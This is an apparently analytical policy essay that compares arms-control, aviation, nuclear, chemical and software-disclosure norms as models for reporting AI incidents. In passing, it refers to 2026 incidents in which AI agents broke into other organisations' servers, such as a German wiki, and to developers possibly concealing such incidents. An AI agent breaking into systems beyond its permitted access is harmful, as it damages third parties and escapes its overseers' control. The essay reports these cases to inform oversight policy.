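In 2000 the two governments agreed to a more ambitious plan, a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. Disputes over missile defence, taxes and liability kept it from opening. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two parties last longer than broad and intrusive ones. The centre was also unlucky, because a new American president with different priorities took office a few months after the agreement. Still, the comparison favours starting with a notice that contains little more than a date and a contact.

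The Hague Code of Conduct extended the idea to any country that wanted to join. Van Diepen (2022) explains in *Origins and Development of the HCoC* that its drafters chose a political commitment over a treaty because a treaty would have needed formal verification and ratification, which could each have taken years. They finished in about three years. Members commit to announcing launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and to filing a yearly declaration of their policies. Membership grew from 93 states in 2002 to 145 in August 2026, although most members have no missiles to announce. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not joined.

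The table compares the two arrangements with a 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan.

| | US–Soviet agreement, 1988 | Hague Code, 2002 | India–Pakistan agreement, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Legally binding | Political commitment | Legally binding |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours | None fixed | 72 hours before a five-day window |
| What it covers | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Ballistic missiles and space rockets, without a firm definition | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, with exceptions |
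| Record | No reported disruption | Uneven | Each side complains of missing notices |

Nobody outside the Hague Code can calculate what share of launches its members announce, because they keep the notices confidential. The public evidence is patchy:

- In early 2008, Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices* reported that the United States had never sent a launch notice through the Code. It began in 2010, when it promised to announce space launches and "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*.
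- Russia sent notices from 2004 and suspended them in January 2008, partly because other members were not sending theirs.
- About a third of members filed the yearly declaration in 2005. More than two thirds did so a few years later, after the Code introduced a simpler form for states with nothing to declare, according to Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022), in *The HCoC at Twenty*.
- The annual meetings of 2014 and 2015 drew 67 and 63 delegations, as NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)* records, which was fewer than half the members.

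Maitre and Meyzonnade call implementation by states with missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory", while Alberque and colleagues call compliance spotty. Maitre and Meyzonnade were describing 2022, as part of an EU-funded project to support the Code. Alberque and colleagues rely mainly on the lapses of the 2000s. Both judgements could be right, but the confidentiality rule prevents anyone from checking.

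Russia's suspension resembles the temporary punishment in the repeated game. Russia withheld its notices while the United States, the largest missile power, gave none. The United States then started sending them, partly in the hope that Russia would resume. But Russia also wanted to make the Code's requirements more optional, which other members had refused to do, and this was a second motive for the suspension.

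China's missile tests show that a state can give notice voluntarily without accepting an obligation to do so again. In 2024 China notified several countries, including the United States, before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. In July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile that came down east of Tonga, and the United States complained that the notice had arrived only hours ahead and contained too little detail. On 11 August the United States and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice. China's ambassador replied that its past notices were voluntary and created no obligation, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). An AI developer that has announced one delayed training run could likewise say that it has no obligation to announce the next.

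The closest parallel to the AI incidents is India's accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile in March 2022. The missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before crashing. The two countries' agreement to notify each other of missile tests excludes cruise missiles. They also had hotlines, but India did not use them, and it publicly acknowledged the launch only about 48 hours later. People planning hotlines for AI need to allow for developers that would rather investigate an incident before reporting it.

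Training runs differ from missile launches in two ways that weaken a notification norm. Rivals can't easily detect a run that a developer doesn't announce. An unannounced run is also unlikely to provoke an attack, so developers gain much less from announcing runs than states gain from announcing launches.

### Encounters at sea

In the 1960s, Soviet and American warships harassed each other at close range, shouldering each other aside and shining lights at each other's bridges. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed off Norway while flying low past the American aircraft carrier Essex. Formal talks began in October 1971, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

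The agreement lists prohibited behaviour and gives ships a set of signals for dangerous situations. Each side must warn mariners and airmen three to five days before any activity that could endanger them. After a hazardous incident, the two navies notify each other directly, and their representatives meet every year to review what happened. The agreement sets no penalties. Alberque and colleagues think it has lasted because the navies negotiated it and run it themselves, which partly shields it from politics. Crews also had a personal interest in the rules, because a collision could kill sailors on both sides.

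Encounters seem to have become less dangerous. According to commonly cited US Navy figures, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. Better relations in the 1970s might explain part of that fall, but the early 1980s were among the tensest years of the Cold War, and the Soviet fleet had grown since the late 1960s. The figures are still weak evidence because they come from one of the parties, "serious" has no fixed meaning, and nobody can observe how the navies would have behaved without the agreement.

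The agreement also did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Moscow considered the warships to be in its territorial waters, while the agreement applies to the high seas. The United States and China signed their own rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, yet Alberque and colleagues report that incidents initiated by Chinese ships and aircraft have increased sharply over the past decade. Such rules seem to help when both sides want to avoid accidents, but much less when one side uses close encounters to press a claim.

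AI developers mostly want to avoid accidents with their agents, which is encouraging. But ships can see one another and fly flags, while an agent's traffic usually carries no reliable mark of who runs it. The two navies were also equally exposed to each other's mistakes, but a hospital or a volunteer-run wiki sends no agents into OpenAI's systems, so it cannot offer restraint in return.

Direct contact between specialists is easier to copy, and it helped OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026. A yearly meeting for developers and frequent victims to review the past year's cases would cost little.

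### The United Nations cyber norms

In July 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime conduct in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency response teams. States should also respond to reasonable requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack. No institution rules on breaches, and the norms set no penalties.

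On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow a set of voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies and hospitals around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. Russia denies responsibility.

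Those charges came in October 2020, almost five years after the blackout, and Russia does not extradite its citizens. By then, the American and British governments had publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya, about eight months after the attack, and the United States and the EU had imposed sanctions. None of this prevented further attacks. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled satellite internet terminals across Europe, and Western governments attribute that attack to Russia too.

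The wording also leaves gaps. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept hidden access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. China denies it. Access alone damages nothing, so the hackers may not have breached the norm on infrastructure, even if they meant to use it in a war.

There is no official count of breaches, so nobody can say whether the norms reduced attacks. Governments still formally support them. They reaffirmed all eleven in 2021, and more than 100 states have joined a UN directory of contact points that opened in 2024. The norms also give victims an agreed standard to cite when they condemn an attack. But there is little evidence that they restrain a state that has decided to attack.

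The comparison with AI is imperfect because these attackers acted on purpose. An agent that breaks into a server by accident would not violate a norm against intentional damage, and its developer probably regrets the break-in. The cyber record is more relevant to the developer's later choice of whether to disclose the break-in. A company that conceals it is deterred only weakly, as these attackers were, by the chance that somebody will establish the truth years later.

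### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident after misreading the same approach instructions. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports in 1976. The FAA pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA receives the reports and removes anything that could identify the people involved. It then returns the strip of the form with the sender's name, stamped with the date, as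 proof of the report.

That proof is valuable because the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over a violation if all of these conditions hold:

- the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days;
- it was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The FAA can still record the violation, even though the promise spares the pilot a penalty. It may act on radar data or a controller's account, but it may not use the NASA report as evidence unless a crime or an accident is involved. The promise binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline its pilot if it learns of the mistake some other way.

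Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics sent about 400 reports a month in the early years. They now send roughly 100,000 a year, and the total has passed two million. NASA's analysts read every report, alert the people who can fix urgent hazards, and study only a fraction in depth. The system shows that a modest office can sort a very large number of reports, which bears on the Frontier Model Forum's worry that compulsory reports of near misses would bury the important ones. Because the system is voluntary, it does not settle whether AI developers should have a duty to report.

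The reports cannot measure how often something goes wrong, and NASA warns that they give only a lower limit. Mistakes that controllers are unlikely to have seen are probably underrepresented, because pilots have less need of the protection they get by reporting them. Trends in the reports can mislead too. Suppose aircraft stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times one year and 800 times the next, while the share of cases that pilots report rises from 10% to 20%. The number of reports would rise from 100 to 160 even though aircraft strayed less often. AI incident figures will have the same problem as long as developers are still learning to look for incidents.

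The main difference is that pilots report their own mistakes to protect their licences, whereas an AI incident is usually a company's responsibility. An AI incident-reporting system modelled on NASA's would take reports from individual engineers, who currently have little protection if they go outside the company.

The FAA's separate scheme for airlines is a closer match. An airline that discovers its own violation can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA promptly, before the agency finds out, and then fixes the cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that 46 of its aircraft had missed inspections for cracks. It then kept flying them for more than a week, on about 1,450 flights, and an FAA supervisor knew. The FAA later proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest paid $7.5 million. Like the FAA's scheme, a safe harbour for AI developers would need to require the company to stop the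 dangerous activity when it reports it. An official other than the company's usual contact would need to check that the activity had stopped.

### Self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals

The American nuclear and chemical industries both began to police themselves after a disaster. The nuclear programme has a much better reputation.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies operating American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All of them are members. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends about two weeks at each plant and grades it. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives see how their plants compare at a yearly meeting, in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the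 grades when setting premiums.

Joseph Rees described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' motive, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes operators share the cost of a serious accident at any plant in the country once that plant's own insurance runs out.

Rees considered the background power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) essential to INPO's influence. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment, and the company's chief executive and president left early the next year.

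Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s, and output rose from 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to 88% in 2000. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same period and operators gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO's reviewers also missed a large hole that acid had eaten over several years in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found it in 2002.

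Chemical companies had a similar motive after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The main American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to adopt the programme's codes on pollution, process safety, transport and other matters. Companies assessed their own progress. In its first decade, the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel any company for breaking the codes.

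Because many chemical companies did not belong to the association, researchers could compare members with non-members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used factories' official reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's releases with those expected from a factory of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. Once the programme was running, members improved more slowly than non-members, while the industry as a whole became cleaner.

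Members may have differed from non-members in ways that the study did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 1988 to 2001, and their result was worse for the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

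But in a companion study of accidents, the same two researchers found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of roughly 70%. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while a gradual release harms people who may never trace it to the source. If that explains the difference, self-policing worked only where companies already suffered from their own failures, whereas the break-ins of 2026 mostly harmed others.

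Sanctions probably also affect who joins. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes and found that those with explicit penalties for misconduct avoided attracting the worst performers. Without penalties, a careless company can join and benefit from the reputation of the careful ones. The White House Accord has no stated penalty, so it runs the same risk.

INPO would be hard to reproduce among AI developers. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so a plant manager could explain a repair to another company without losing customers. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies compete with one another and worry about revealing proprietary methods. AI developers compete even more directly. INPO's visits also depend on secrecy. A federal appeals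 court strengthened that secrecy in 1992 when it ruled that the NRC could withhold from the public INPO reports it had received voluntarily. Embedded evaluators such as METR's staff at Anthropic are the nearest equivalent, but they come from outside the industry, and no insurer is known to base premiums on their findings.

### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Software companies long complained that researchers who published security flaws were helping criminals, while researchers complained that companies ignored private reports. Under the compromise, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder first tells the company privately, the company confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and then both publish. If they cannot reach each other or disagree, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help.

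A deadline stops the company from delaying a fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known standard after 2014. If the company has not released a fix by then, Project Zero publishes the flaw. It allows up to 14 extra days when a fix is nearly ready. The deadline is seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

Companies usually meet the deadline. Project Zero's figures for February 2015 to July 2019 cover 1,434 flaws.

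| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired within 90 days | 1,224 | 85% |
| Repaired in the extra 14 days | 174 | 12% |
| Published without a repair | 36 | 3% |

The average repair time also fell, from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021, when only one repair missed its deadline. These figures overstate how quickly the industry as a whole repairs flaws, because Project Zero mostly studies products of large companies with full-time security staff. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may struggle to meet the same deadline.

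There is independent evidence that publication itself makes companies act. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. Publication also alerts attackers to the flaw, which is why the finder waits before publishing.

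In July 2025, Project Zero also began a trial in which it publishes the company's name, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details. Customers then know that a repair is due, which removes the doubt that, according to disclosure theory, lets a company keep quiet about bad news. An AI developer could similarly announce that it had found an incident and say when it would publish a full report.

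The deadline works because someone outside the company knows about the flaw and can publish it. In most of the AI incidents of 2026, only the developer knew, so nobody else could set a deadline. The German wiki was an exception, because outside researchers revealed it. Embedded evaluators could take the finder's role, but only if their contracts allowed them to publish when a deadline passed. For break-ins, the seven-day rule is a better model than the 90-day one, because the agent has already used the flaw.

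### Which conditions hold among AI developers

Few of these norms had every advantage, but one strong advantage could make up for a missing one. The missile agreement has lasted without a neutral recipient or any protection for reporters, because each side can see the other's launches. NASA's system covers mistakes that nobody else may have seen, so it relies on a trusted recipient and a promise of leniency. INPO's inspections make up for the fact that outsiders cannot watch a control room. Responsible Care's members had a shared reputation to protect but faced neither inspections nor penalties, and their pollution record was poor.

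Most of these cases are famous, and only the studies of Responsible Care compare participants with similar companies that did not join. The table is therefore a rough guide to what AI developers lacked as of early December 2026.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold among AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Observable conduct | Missile launches, which satellites and radars detect | **Mostly no.** Outsiders cannot tell what a cluster is training, and few victims noticed the break-ins of 2026 themselves. |
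| Shared reputation | Nuclear operators, who all suffer from one plant's accident | **Partly.** One company's incident can bring scrutiny of the whole industry, as the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry did, but customers can also move to a rival that seems safer. |
| Neutral recipient | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | **Not yet.** CAISSI does not regulate, but it belongs to a government that is investigating developers. The Frontier Model Forum's channel serves only its members, and Singapore's pilot is a proposal. |
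| Protection for reporters | Pilots who report within 10 days | **Barely.** The White House task force has asked agencies for leniency, but no published rule guarantees it, and victims and states can still sue. |
| A sanction in reserve | The NRC behind INPO, and publication after 90 days | **Partly.** The EU can fine developers, and state laws cover a short list of severe incidents. The task force has no statutory power, and the White House Accord sets no penalty. |
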